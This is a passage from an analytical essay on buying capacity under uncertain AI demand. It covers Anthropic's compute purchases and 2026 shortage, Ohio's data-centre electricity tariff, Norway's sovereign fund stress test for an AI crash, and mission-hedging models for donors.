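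Patel also pointed out that even the slowest of Amodei's timelines seemed to require enormous purchases by 2029. Amodei replied that the industry was on course to make them. It was adding perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centres in 2026, and if that tripled each year, it would add about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that comes to at least $3 trillion a year. Patel noted that these figures were for the whole industry, and Amodei would not give figures for Anthropic. Patel concluded that Amodei's outlook was compatible with thinking that trillions of dollars of value were ten years away. Amodei rejected this, saying he found it hard to imagine a world without trillions in AI revenue before 2030.

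### How much to buy when demand is uncertain

The standard method for this kind of decision is the newsvendor rule. Suppose a newspaper seller buys papers for $1 each in the morning, sells them for $3, and throws away any that are left. Ordering one paper too few costs the seller $2 in lost profit, and ordering one too many costs $1. Call these costs Cu and Co, and let F be the probability that the seller's order covers the day's demand. The seller should keep adding papers until the next one is as likely to lose money as to make it, allowing for the size of each:

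(1 − F) × Cu = F × Co

Solving for F gives:

F = Cu / (Cu + Co) = 2 / (2 + 1) ≈ 67%

The best order is therefore the 67th percentile of demand, which is enough for two days out of three.

Amodei gave Patel a simplified example with the same prices. A company spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half of it serves customers and supports $150 billion of revenue, and the other half trains new models. Each dollar of compute for customers brings in $3, so the company should also buy up to the 67th percentile if training is a separate, fixed expense. If it had to add a dollar of training for every dollar of service, $2 of compute would bring in $3, and it should buy only up to the 33rd percentile.

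Researchers can use spare compute, and a customer who leaves during a shortage may never come back. Both are reasons to buy more. But a company that can rent extra compute at short notice loses only the difference in price when it runs short. If short-notice compute costs twice as much as compute bought in advance, Cu falls from $2 to $1 and the best order falls to the 50th percentile. If it costs 50% more, the best order is the 33rd percentile.

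The newsvendor rule maximises average profit and does not account for the risk of ruin. The table shows how much difference that makes for four possible orders. It uses the two figures that Amodei mentioned in December, with an assumed 10% chance that demand will be below $20 billion and a 10% chance that it will be above $50 billion. (Amodei did not give probabilities for them.) The calculations also assume that demand follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which puts the median at about $32 billion, and that training costs $10 billion.

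| Compute for customers | Demand it can serve | Percentile of demand | Average profit | Profit if demand is $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.7 billion | $20 billion | 10th | $3.0 billion | $3.3 billion |
| $10 billion | $30 billion | 44th | $7.1 billion | $0 |
| $12.3 billion | $37 billion | 67th | $7.8 billion | −$2.3 billion |
| $16.7 billion | $50 billion | 90th | $6.1 billion | −$6.7 billion |

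Under the newsvendor rule, the company would choose the third row. But that order would leave it $2.3 billion short in a 10th percentile year, and it would fail if it had no savings and could not borrow. Under Amodei's rule, it would choose the second row, the largest order it can pay for in such a year. Avoiding ruin therefore lowers the order from the 67th percentile to the 44th. This reduces average profit by only about $0.7 billion, because orders near the best one earn almost as much. With $2.3 billion in savings, the company could return to the 67th percentile. The Kelly rule gives a company that reinvests its earnings every year a similar reason to order less.

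The same example answers part of Patel's objection. If the company raised its 90th percentile for demand from $50 billion to $500 billion but kept its 10th percentile at $20 billion, Amodei's rule would still allow it only $10 billion of compute for customers. Two people can therefore disagree by years about when AI will transform the economy and still buy the same amount of compute, as long as they agree about how low demand could be in a bad year. Amodei's purchases are some evidence about the pessimistic end of his forecast but little evidence about the middle.

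Patel's argument about geniuses who start their own companies is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the pessimistic end. If the models could earn money without waiting for customers, slow adoption would limit revenue less. Patel suspected that he and Amodei meant different things by the phrase. A company can also act on a bold forecast without risking bankruptcy by selling more shares to people who believe it, since shareholders cannot demand their money back.

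### The shortage of 2026

At Anthropic's developer conference in May, Amodei said that the company had planned for tenfold growth but that its revenue and usage had grown 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter. *Fortune*'s headline, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), leaves out "annualised". Revenue that triples every three months grows 81-fold in a year, so Anthropic's roughly tripled over the quarter, from about $10 billion a year to $30 billion. Tenfold annual growth would have taken it to about $18 billion by the end of the quarter.

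Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had complained for months about increasingly strict usage limits, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. The shortage doesn't fully explain their dissatisfaction. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that three bugs had also been making the tool worse since early March, and that Anthropic could not reproduce them at first.

In May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI. The deal gave Anthropic 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of capacity within a month, which let it double the five-hour usage limits on most of its paid Claude Code plans. In April it had signed deals with Google, Broadcom and Amazon for up to ten gigawatts, but large new data centres take much longer to build.

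Buying compute at short notice was expensive. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, reported in June that Anthropic was paying it $1.25 billion a month. By October the two companies had expanded their agreements to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its compute costs, and reported that this compute cost "significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. A $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations also contributed to the loss. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a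 $63bn chip deal*, puts compute at 58% of third-quarter revenue, up from 48% in the second.

### Did Anthropic buy too little?

A shortage does not by itself show that the order was too small. A company that followed the newsvendor rule in the example above would run short in one year out of three, and one that also protected itself against ruin would run short in more than half of all years. Amodei had told Patel in February that Anthropic's purchases would not cover the full tenfold growth, so a shortage would have been possible even if demand had grown only as fast as planned.

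The shortage also came too early to test what Amodei said in December. Data centres take one to two years to build, so he was then deciding on compute for 2027. The capacity that ran out in spring 2026 depended mostly on choices made in 2024 and early 2025, when Anthropic was far smaller and less able to absorb a mistake.

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion, the higher of the two figures Amodei gave in December. One result at the top of the forecast range is a mild sign that the range was too low. However, growth had slowed by the autumn. Third-quarter revenue was 12 times as high as a year before, but 47% higher than in the second quarter, an annualised rate of about 4.6-fold. Tenfold annual growth was thus a reasonable forecast for the year as a whole, but much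 of the growth came sooner than Anthropic had prepared for.

Revenue probably understates demand, because it leaves out what customers would have bought if Anthropic had had more computing power. The effects of the shortage are also hard to separate from those of Anthropic's other problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, but mostly blames disappointing models and customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data.

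Anthropic seems to have been able to afford the shortage. Between the second and third quarters, its compute costs rose by $4.3 billion and its revenue by $5.4 billion, so the added revenue covered the added cost even at higher prices. This supports Anthropic's decision to order cautiously, because a company loses much less by ordering too little if it can rent what it lacks. But Anthropic was fortunate that a competitor had a large data centre to spare. It might not find another if every AI company ran short at once, which could easily happen if AI began to transform the economy.

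### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic published its finances in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Journalists then reported very different totals for its compute commitments. Two *Fortune* articles published on the same day, Kahn's *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) and Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), gave three totals between them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic left its own total blank until November and revised it eight days later. The totals differ mostly because they include different things.

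| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn | Future purchases from cloud companies, including $120.5 billion from SpaceX |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of signed deals, plus $125–150 billion for capacity arriving from 2028 to 2031 |
| $750 billion | Kahn | Apparently the $475 billion, the upper estimate of $150 billion, and $125.2 billion of leases |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | A rough figure from before Anthropic published its total |
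| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases on 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | Anthropic's revised total on 10 November |

Only part of the $900.9 billion is a fixed debt. The firmest part is the $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). About $213.8 billion of the 2 November total depends on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, or comes with a right to cancel, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic, Amended*. The payments are also spread over many years. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months to September 2027 and expects to pay $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

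Anthropic's customers have committed to paying it much less than it has agreed to spend. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which is around 1% of its spending commitments.

A rough calculation shows how long Anthropic's money would last if its revenue stopped growing or fell. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. It had $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's count, and its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Apart from compute and the donation charge, it spent about $5.7 billion in the third quarter. The calculation assumes that those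 other costs stay the same, that the company pays for everything it has agreed to buy, and that it borrows nothing. The money would then last until some time in 2030 if revenue stopped growing, or until early 2029 if revenue halved immediately and stayed there.

Few people would give more than a 10% chance to an outcome worse than a halving, so Anthropic could probably still meet its obligations for at least two years in a 10th percentile scenario. It could meet all of them through 2045 only with enough revenue, which nobody can forecast. The cushion comes mainly from shareholders, whereas Amodei stressed profit margins in his explanation in December. Anthropic also had some luck with timing when it raised the money. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI shares had fallen sharply that autumn and American share indexes were at seven-month lows on the day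 Anthropic's shares began trading, yet Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price.

Some of the company's other sources of money would be less help in a bad year. According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but it can defer part of that if Anthropic misses revenue targets. A hedge should pay off mainly in the outcome that would otherwise hurt most, but this money is easiest to get when Anthropic is growing quickly and needs it least.

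Two other arrangements let Anthropic change course. It can leave its SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so it does not have to spend the whole $120.5 billion. But SpaceX can leave on the same terms, and Cape Fear Advisors note that it could do so before most of the replacement capacity arrives. Anthropic is also starting to lease dedicated data centres, where it secures the buildings and power early but waits to order chips until it is more certain what it needs. Like the city's pilot programme, this costs money now and keeps a larger step possible.

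### Larger and smaller bets

OpenAI committed to spend much more relative to its revenue. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year on average. Sources report that Altman expected annualized revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of that year, so the average yearly commitment was nearly nine times revenue. Anthropic's obligations from October 2026 to the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year, or 1.6 times its third-quarter revenue rate.

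The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because OpenAI's figure included plans that were not yet firm. For example, Nvidia's finance chief said in December 2025 that Nvidia and OpenAI had still not completed an agreement for a $100 billion investment announced in September. By February 2026, according to CNBC, OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. That is still a third more than Anthropic's obligations up to the same date.

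A larger order could be right for a company that expects the leader in AI to keep its lead permanently, because a shortage of compute would then lose it far more than a year's sales. A larger order could also be a mistake. Amodei told Patel he had the impression that some competitors had not "written down the spreadsheet", though he was not a neutral judge of them.

The biggest technology companies can follow the newsvendor answer more closely. Amazon planned to invest $200 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*. Each has large profits from other businesses, so buying too much computing power would be expensive but probably not ruinous.

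Apple spent far less. Its total capital investment was about $13 billion in its 2025 financial year, and in January 2026 it announced that it would use Google's Gemini models to help power Siri, its voice assistant. This choice could make sense even if Apple expects AI to be important, because it earns most of its money from devices and can rent models from companies that have already paid to develop them. If renting costs only a quarter more than building, Cu is a quarter of Co, and under the newsvendor rule Apple should buy only enough to meet the 20th percentile of demand. But the price of renting may rise, and if AI became valuable enough for Google to keep its best models for itself, Apple would lack them when they mattered most.

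## Electricity companies asked to build for AI data centres

If an electricity company builds too many power lines, its other customers usually pay, because regulators let it spread the cost of its network across everyone's bills, whereas if Anthropic buys too much computing power, its shareholders lose money. Power lines can last 40 years, and an electricity company has no special insight into how much power AI will need even five years from now.

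By May 2024, more than 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio, part of the American Electric Power group (AEP), to supply new data centres at about 90 sites, with a combined demand of over 30,000 megawatts (MW). The combined demand of AEP Ohio's existing customers had peaked at between 8,000 and 10,500 MW in recent years, according to Evans, in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*.

Energy specialists also struggle to forecast AI's demand for electricity. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* traces that demand to three uncertain trends: how efficient the systems are, how much people use them, and what new things they can do. But waiting for a better forecast was also risky. Central Ohio imports its electricity over long-distance lines, and planners at the utility AEP found that another 1,500 MW of demand on top of 10,000 MW would overload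 parts of the network. If AEP had turned data centres away, the state would have lost investment.

In March 2023, AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio while it studied the network. If it had refused permanently, it would have been betting that almost none of the 30,000 MW of demand was real, and building for the full amount would have been a bet on all of it.

### The terms Ohio chose

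In May 2024, AEP Ohio asked the state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), to approve a special tariff for large data centres. The interested parties split into two camps, which filed rival settlements in October. The commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart sided with AEP Ohio. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, cryptocurrency miners and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association opposed it, and most of them signed the other settlement. On 9 July 2025 the commission adopted AEP Ohio's settlement, with changes, by five votes to none, according to minutes from PUCO (2025).

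The commission's order, which Walmart (2025) later submitted in a Florida rate case, compares the two proposals. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* gives the terms now in force.

| Term | Adopted tariff | Rival proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | New data centres above 25 MW | Any new customer above 50 MW, if AEP Ohio proves that the network is short of capacity |
| Minimum payment | Up to 85% of reserved capacity | Up to 75–85%, with lower limits for longer contracts |
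| Contract length | Up to 4 years of build-up, plus 8 | Up to 4 years of build-up, plus 8, 10 or 12 |
| Early exit | 5 years after the build-up, for 3 years' minimum charges | After year 5 for a one-year fee, or after year 7 or 9 for nothing, depending on the contract |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges, unless the customer has a strong credit rating and ample cash | Similar, but only above 75 MW, and either a strong rating or ample cash is enough |

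The minimum share rises with size, from 72.5% for a 50 MW data centre to the full 85% at about 117 MW. A customer with a four-year build-up can first leave after year nine, and must then pay an exit fee of three years' charges, the same amount it would have owed for the rest of the 12 years. A customer that cancels before it connects must repay AEP Ohio's construction costs.

### Who pays if only half the demand appears

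Suppose a utility builds lines that cost $100 million a year for data centres that have reserved a total of 1,000 MW. It charges $100,000 a year per megawatt, so the data centres cover the whole cost if they use all they reserved. The table shows what happens if they use only half.

| What happens | Minimum payment | Data centres pay per year | Other customers pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every data centre uses half its reservation | None | $50 million | $50 million |
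| Every data centre uses half its reservation | 85% | $85 million | $15 million |
| Half the data centres close but keep paying | 85% | $92.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Half the data centres close and go bankrupt | 85%, with collateral for half of it | $71 million | $29 million |

Without collateral, the bankruptcies would leave other customers paying $50 million, as if there had been no minimum payment at all.

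The minimum payment also makes the regulator's own forecast less important, because it moves most of the risk to the companies that were confident enough to ask for the power. Suppose the commissioners think there is a 30% to 70% chance that only half the demand will appear, with every data centre using half its reservation. The expected cost to other customers is then $15 million to $35 million a year without a minimum payment, and $4.5 million to $10.5 million with one.

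However, 12 years of payments cover only part of a line's life. In the example they come to about $1 billion, a quarter of what the lines would cost over 40 years. If the data centres then left and nobody else needed the lines, other customers would pay the rest.

The two sides in Ohio disagreed about how serious this risk was. Higgins, a witness for an industry group called the Data Center Coalition, calculated that even a 60% minimum on 6,407 MW would bring in $2.1 billion over eight years in today's money. A new high-voltage line would cost $1.2 billion over 40 years. According to the order, AEP Ohio replied that he had assumed the best case.

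Whether minimum payments would cover the cost of new lines depends on how many the data centres need. AEP's planners thought that central Ohio might need one new line when demand reached 11,500 MW and three when it reached 14,500 MW. Three lines would cost $3.6 billion at Higgins's price, but by his method even an 85% minimum would bring in only about $3 billion.

### What a signature is worth as evidence

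A developer who signs such a contract is making a bet, so the signature is some evidence of what the developer believes. Suppose a developer will lose $100 million by reserving power it turns out not to need, and will make an extra $300 million if it does need it. If q is the developer's credence that it will need the power, signing pays on average when:

300q > 100(1 − q)

This is true whenever q is above 25%. Without a minimum payment, a developer has almost nothing to lose, so it makes sense to reserve power for almost any project, however unlikely. A developer who plans one data centre might ask four utilities for power, and the four requests would look like four data centres.

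The signature shows only that q is above the threshold, and the threshold falls as the possible gain rises. If the developer stood to make $1.9 billion, a credence of just over 5% would be enough to justify signing. The largest AI companies are probably closer to this second case. On Higgins's figures, an 85% minimum on one gigawatt (1,000 MW) would come to about $460 million over eight years. That is less than 1% of what the computing power would cost at the price Amodei gave Patel. A company buying that much computing power would willingly pay the minimum to avoid owning chips it couldn't switch on.

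A refusal to sign is also ambiguous, because a small developer with good prospects may be unable to provide the collateral. Neither choice is strong evidence about whether transformative AI is coming. A company might sign because it expects ordinary chatbots to sell well.

### From 30,000 megawatts to 5,642

When the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio began taking requests again and charged developers between $10,000 and $100,000 for an engineering study. Developers paid for studies covering 13,023 MW. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks* reports that by 12 February 2026, after seeing the contracts, they had signed for 5,642 MW. That is less than a fifth of the original requests.

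AEP Ohio said the tariff had filtered out speculative projects, as intended. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association told Evans that the company had never used the 30,000 MW figure for planning, so the figure's disappearance proved little.

AEP's forecasts support the manufacturers on this point. AEP's *2024 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2024), slides for the regional grid operator PJM, began with 35,000 MW of requests in Ohio. AEP counted only the 11,200 MW for which developers controlled the land and multiplied that by 60%, the minimum payment at the time, to reach 6,700 MW. In September 2025, AEP (2025) multiplied the 13,000 MW of study requests by the new minimum of 85% to reach 11,100 MW. AEP's forecast rose by two-thirds after the commission approved a tariff meant to weed out doubtful projects. Five months later, developers had signed for only about half that amount.

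The mistake was to treat a minimum payment as a prediction of demand. A customer that must pay for 85% of the capacity it reserves may still use much less, and a prospective customer may never sign a contract. The error can be expensive, because PJM uses demand forecasts when it pays power stations to be available in future years, and customers bear the cost. Utility Dive reports that the manufacturers put the overestimate at 3,300 MW or more. That is roughly the difference between 60% and 85% of 13,000 MW. AEP Ohio has since said that PJM will plan using the load under signed contracts.

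Most of AEP Ohio's data centre load also falls outside the tariff. The company had signed contracts for 12,219 MW, about two-thirds of the total in February, before the new terms took effect. Those customers are exempt for now, though a pending rate case could change that.

### Building in stages and switching off at peak times

AEP Ohio also limits its risk by building in stages. It sorts developers in central Ohio into groups according to how much capacity each upgrade of the regional network will add. By February 2026, developers there had signed for 4,842 MW. Like the city's pilot, this lets the company put off the larger expense, here a later line, until enough customers have committed to it. But lines take years to build, so a developer in a late group may go elsewhere.

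Another option is to connect data centres that agree to use less power at peak times. Suppose a region's lines can carry 11,000 MW and its existing customers use 10,000 MW in the busiest hours. The region can supply another 1,000 MW of ordinary data centres, or 2,000 MW of data centres that will halve their demand in those hours. Expensive chips would stand idle during those hours, but if the AI boom faded, nobody would have paid for an extra line that was no longer needed.

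In 2025, Google and AEP's subsidiary in Indiana and Michigan filed a contract for reducing demand, according to EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide, including solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting to connect to a grid. Flexible connection agreements are among the measures that could free up significant capacity, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*.

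### Slower connections and higher bills

AEP Ohio's pause lasted 28 months. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), a brief from a free-market think tank, argues that the pause and the tariff penalise the large, flexible customers that a utility should welcome. Slow grid connections elsewhere have led many developers to plan their own gas-fired power, though the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* finds that many of these projects are still at an early stage.

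AEP Ohio said it needed the time to study its network. It was probably right that signing more contracts would not have delivered power sooner without new lines. But the company took 14 months to propose a tariff, and the commission took another 14 to approve one. A regulator that settled the terms before the requests arrived could avoid much of that delay.

The manufacturers have appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court, arguing that a utility should not single out one industry. They have a point in principle, since a factory that closes can leave a power line unused, as a data centre can. AEP Ohio told the commission that data centres were causing the exceptional growth in demand, and that stricter terms for every large customer might drive away factories that create more jobs. Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the state's consumer advocate defended the tariff before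 the court in March 2026.

Critics also doubt that the tariff protects households. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) notes that AEP told investors minimum payments were raising its revenue. The association's expert witness had warned of several billion dollars in new costs to customers. AEP replied in Mahoning Matters that firm contracts prevent stranded investment, meaning unused lines that someone must still pay for.

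Both sides could be partly right, because a minimum payment protects households from paying for unused lines but does not stop data centres from pushing up the price of electricity itself. In August 2026, five data centre companies agreed to help customers struggling with their bills. *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit* (Shillcock, 2026) puts their contribution at $8.4 million, enough for about 21,000 people, while *Data centers donate to AEP Ohio bills fund* (Donaldson, 2026) puts it at $18 million. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of a single high-voltage line.

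### Contracts compared with the forecast for 2030

The tariff has not stopped growth. Howland (2026) reports in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* that by October 2026, AEP had contracts with large customers for 84 gigawatts across all its states, 22% more than before. Most of the increase came from one planned 10.4-gigawatt data centre in Ohio, which would need about as much power as all of AEP Ohio's customers together have used at recent peaks. With a customer that large, the tariff's protection for other customers depends heavily on whether one developer can pay.

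T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* reports that AEP's chief executive, Bill Fehrman, said in February that the company's expected load was "not speculative" because customers had signed for it. The IEA's November 2026 outlook gives a reason for doubt, since it found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, and the IEA does not expect developers to build them all. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that data centres worldwide would still double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 if governments keep to the policies they have announced, as the IEA's *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026) assumes.

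If AEP's customers used 80% of their 84 gigawatts around the clock, they would consume about 590 terawatt-hours a year. The IEA expects the annual consumption of all the world's data centres to grow by less than that, roughly 500 terawatt-hours, by 2030. Some of AEP's customers will connect after 2030, and some are not data centres. Even so, if the IEA is roughly right, many companies that have signed contracts with AEP or its competitors will start late or use much less power than they reserved.

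## Investors who fear both an AI boom and an AI crash

Investors can't get a guarantee of a share's price the way an electricity company can get a data centre to guarantee its payments. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, invests roughly $2 trillion of the country's oil and gas money abroad, about 70% of it in shares. Much of its recent profit came from a few American technology companies that are spending heavily on AI. The fund will probably gain if AI transforms the economy, and it will lose a great deal if AI disappoints investors.

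### What an AI crash would cost Norway

The fund's managers, Norges Bank Investment Management, publish yearly estimates of how various disasters would affect the fund. *Stress testing* includes an "AI correction", in which heavy spending on AI fails to raise productivity. Investors then expect lower profits and demand a higher return for the risk of owning shares. The trouble spreads as people feel poorer and lenders become nervous, and central banks cut short-term interest rates in response. The managers translate this scenario into changes in a few quantities, such as dividend growth and real interest rates (interest rates after inflation), and use those to reprice everything the fund owned at the end of 2025.

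| Holding | Value (billion kroner) | Change | Gain or loss (billion kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 14,844 | −53% | −7,888 |
| Bonds | 5,655 | +10% | +582 |
| Real assets, such as property | 853 | −16% | −133 |
| Whole fund, including cash | 21,286 | −35% | −7,439 |

The same managers estimate that a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis would cost the fund 30%. In their AI scenario a year earlier, the fund lost only 18%. They made the new scenario harsher because AI spending had grown and a few companies made up a larger share of the market.

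The fund has not reduced its AI holdings in response. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled American technology shares, the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, had no plans to change its technology holdings, according to AsianInvestor's *World’s largest SWF maintains tech stance despite DeepSeek AI shock*. In February 2026 the finance ministry asked Norges Bank, the central bank, about the risk of having so much money in so few companies. The bank replied in September, in *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index*, that it did not recommend a cap on any company, sector or country, and that the risk "must be accepted".

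Norges Bank gives some good practical reasons against caps. A cap on technology companies would miss the many other companies whose share prices depend on AI, and a cap on single companies would stop working if a company split in two. The bank also found that lower caps on individual companies have consistently produced lower returns since 1994. This evidence is weaker, because the period ends with the largest companies at the height of their success, so caps were almost bound to look bad. The bank also notes that American shares did poorly for about a decade after the market became similarly concentrated in the late 1960s and around 2000.

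A simple calculation shows how confident the fund would have to be before selling made sense. In the AI scenario, shares fall by 53% and bonds rise by 10%, so every 100 kroner moved from shares to bonds saves 63 kroner. If the crash doesn't come and shares beat bonds by x points over the same period, the move costs x kroner instead. With a credence of p in the crash, the move pays on average when:

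63p > x(1 − p)

If shares would otherwise beat bonds by 20 points, the probability of a crash, p, has to be above 24% to justify selling, and that threshold rises to 49% if shares would beat bonds by 60 points in an AI boom. The fund's shares returned more than 70% in the three years before the bank's letter. An investor who takes both the boom and the crash seriously may therefore have no reason to sell, even if they think a crash is moderately likely.

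The fund can also survive the loss, since it would still have nearly two-thirds of its money. A standing rule keeps shares close to 70% of the fund, so the fund would buy shares after a crash. In the AI scenario, shares would drop to about half of the fund, and it would have to buy roughly 2.7 trillion kroner of shares to restore the balance, which works well if prices recover.

Tangen worries more about a long slump. In an August 2026 speech, he said a lost decade would be "the ultimate test of the fund model" (Chief Investment Officer, *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*). He told the news agency NTB that companies used to run into different problems, but that a single problem could now sink many of them (Digi.no, *Tangen*).

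### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI shares fell sharply three months later. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, had its worst day in 19 months, dropping 5.52%, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026). The chipmakers AMD and Micron each lost more than 17%. The website 24/7 Wall St. reported that the main index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

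U.S. stocks fell again on 4 December, after reports that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) gives the Nasdaq's close as 24,187, about 12% below its October record.

Norway's fund lost 8% of its value, or over $160 billion, in just over four months to 6 November, mainly because of American companies, according to Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the loss in the AI scenario. After large gains earlier in the year, the chip index was still up 35.9% for 2026 on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026).

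The more worrying difference from the scenario is that the managers had assumed central banks would cut interest rates and bonds would gain 10%, but in October the fund reported a $30 billion loss as rising rates hit its bonds (Euronews, *World’s largest wealth fund posts $30bn loss as rising rates hit bonds*, 2026). Bonds did gain on 4 December, when investors wanted something safer than shares, but traders still saw a 95% chance that the American central bank would raise rates the following week. If bonds lost 10% in the AI scenario instead of gaining 10%, the fund's total loss would rise from 35% to about 40%.

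AI companies' shares did not all fall together either, which matters to anyone who buys "AI shares" as a single bet on AI. On the day the chip index lost 6.4%, Anthropic's shares rose more than 4% to a record, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026).

### Investing in the thing you are worried about

Some donors would want to own AI shares even if they expected no extra profit from them. In *A generalized strategy of ‘mission hedging’*, Hillebrandt (2018) imagines a foundation whose only aim is to prevent dangerous climate change. If it invests in fossil fuel companies, it will have more money when the world burns more fuel, which is when its grants are most needed. This strategy is called mission hedging. Roth Tran (2019) modelled it for charitable endowments and found that they may benefit from investing more than usual in companies they object to.

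Carla, the philanthropist with a 30% credence in early arrival, could do the same with AI. Suppose she invests $10 million for a few years, until she knows whether transformative AI is arriving early. If it is, each dollar will do three times as much good. An ordinary index fund would turn her money into $15 million either way. AI shares have a 30% chance of booming. They would turn her money into $29 million if they boom and $9 million if they don't, so they also average $15 million.

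If returns are linear and AI shares boom exactly when AI arrives early, the shares let her do 35% more good on average than the index fund. If the boom is unrelated to when AI arrives, they let her do no more good than the index fund. The table shows the cases in between and the results for logarithmic returns.

| Correlation between AI shares and early arrival | Extra good from buying only AI shares, linear returns | Best share of her money in AI shares, logarithmic returns |
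|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 47% |
| 1 | 35% | 94% |

With linear returns, Carla should put everything into AI shares if the correlation is positive, however weak. With logarithmic returns and a correlation of 0.3, AI shares alone would be worse than the index fund alone, but a mixture would be better than either. So the case for hedging depends heavily on how closely AI shares follow AI itself.

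### Dickens's model for donors worried about AI

Michael Dickens, a researcher who writes about investing for donors, thought Roth Tran's result left out the most useful number. He wrote in *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* that the result shows altruists should put more than zero into mission hedging, but not whether that means 1% or 100%. In 2022 Dickens applied his own model to AI. It compares putting the next dollar into a basket of AI shares with putting it into the best diversified portfolio, which the donor buys partly with borrowed money.

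Two of the three main inputs to the answer are how the usefulness of money changes as AI progresses and how unpredictable that progress is. Dickens mostly assumed that the usefulness of money rises in proportion to AI progress, but admitted he had little justification for this. Unpredictability matters because there's no point in insuring against something that never varies. He estimated the standard deviation of AI progress, the size of a typical surprise, at between 4% and 20% a year. The low figures came from changes in public forecasts of AI, and the high ones from the revenues of American industries.

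The remaining input is the correlation between the hedge and AI progress. Across all American industries, Dickens found a correlation of only about 0.2 between an industry's revenue and its share prices. Chip shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI tests, compared with 0.15 for the whole American market, so choosing chipmakers over the market barely raised the correlation. He concluded that the correlation would be at most 0.3 for a simple AI portfolio and at most about 0.5 for a cleverer one.

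On these figures, hedging usually did worse than the diversified portfolio. Dickens assumed that AI shares return 7% a year with a volatility of 25%, meaning that a typical year's return is 25 points above or below the average. A global mixture of shares and bonds returns only 5%, but its volatility is 9%. An investor who borrows at 2% can hold 2.8 times as much of the mixture, which brings the risk up to 25%, and earn on average:

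2% + 2.8 × (5% − 2%) ≈ 10%

AI shares therefore start three points a year behind, and have to make up the difference by paying out when money is most useful.

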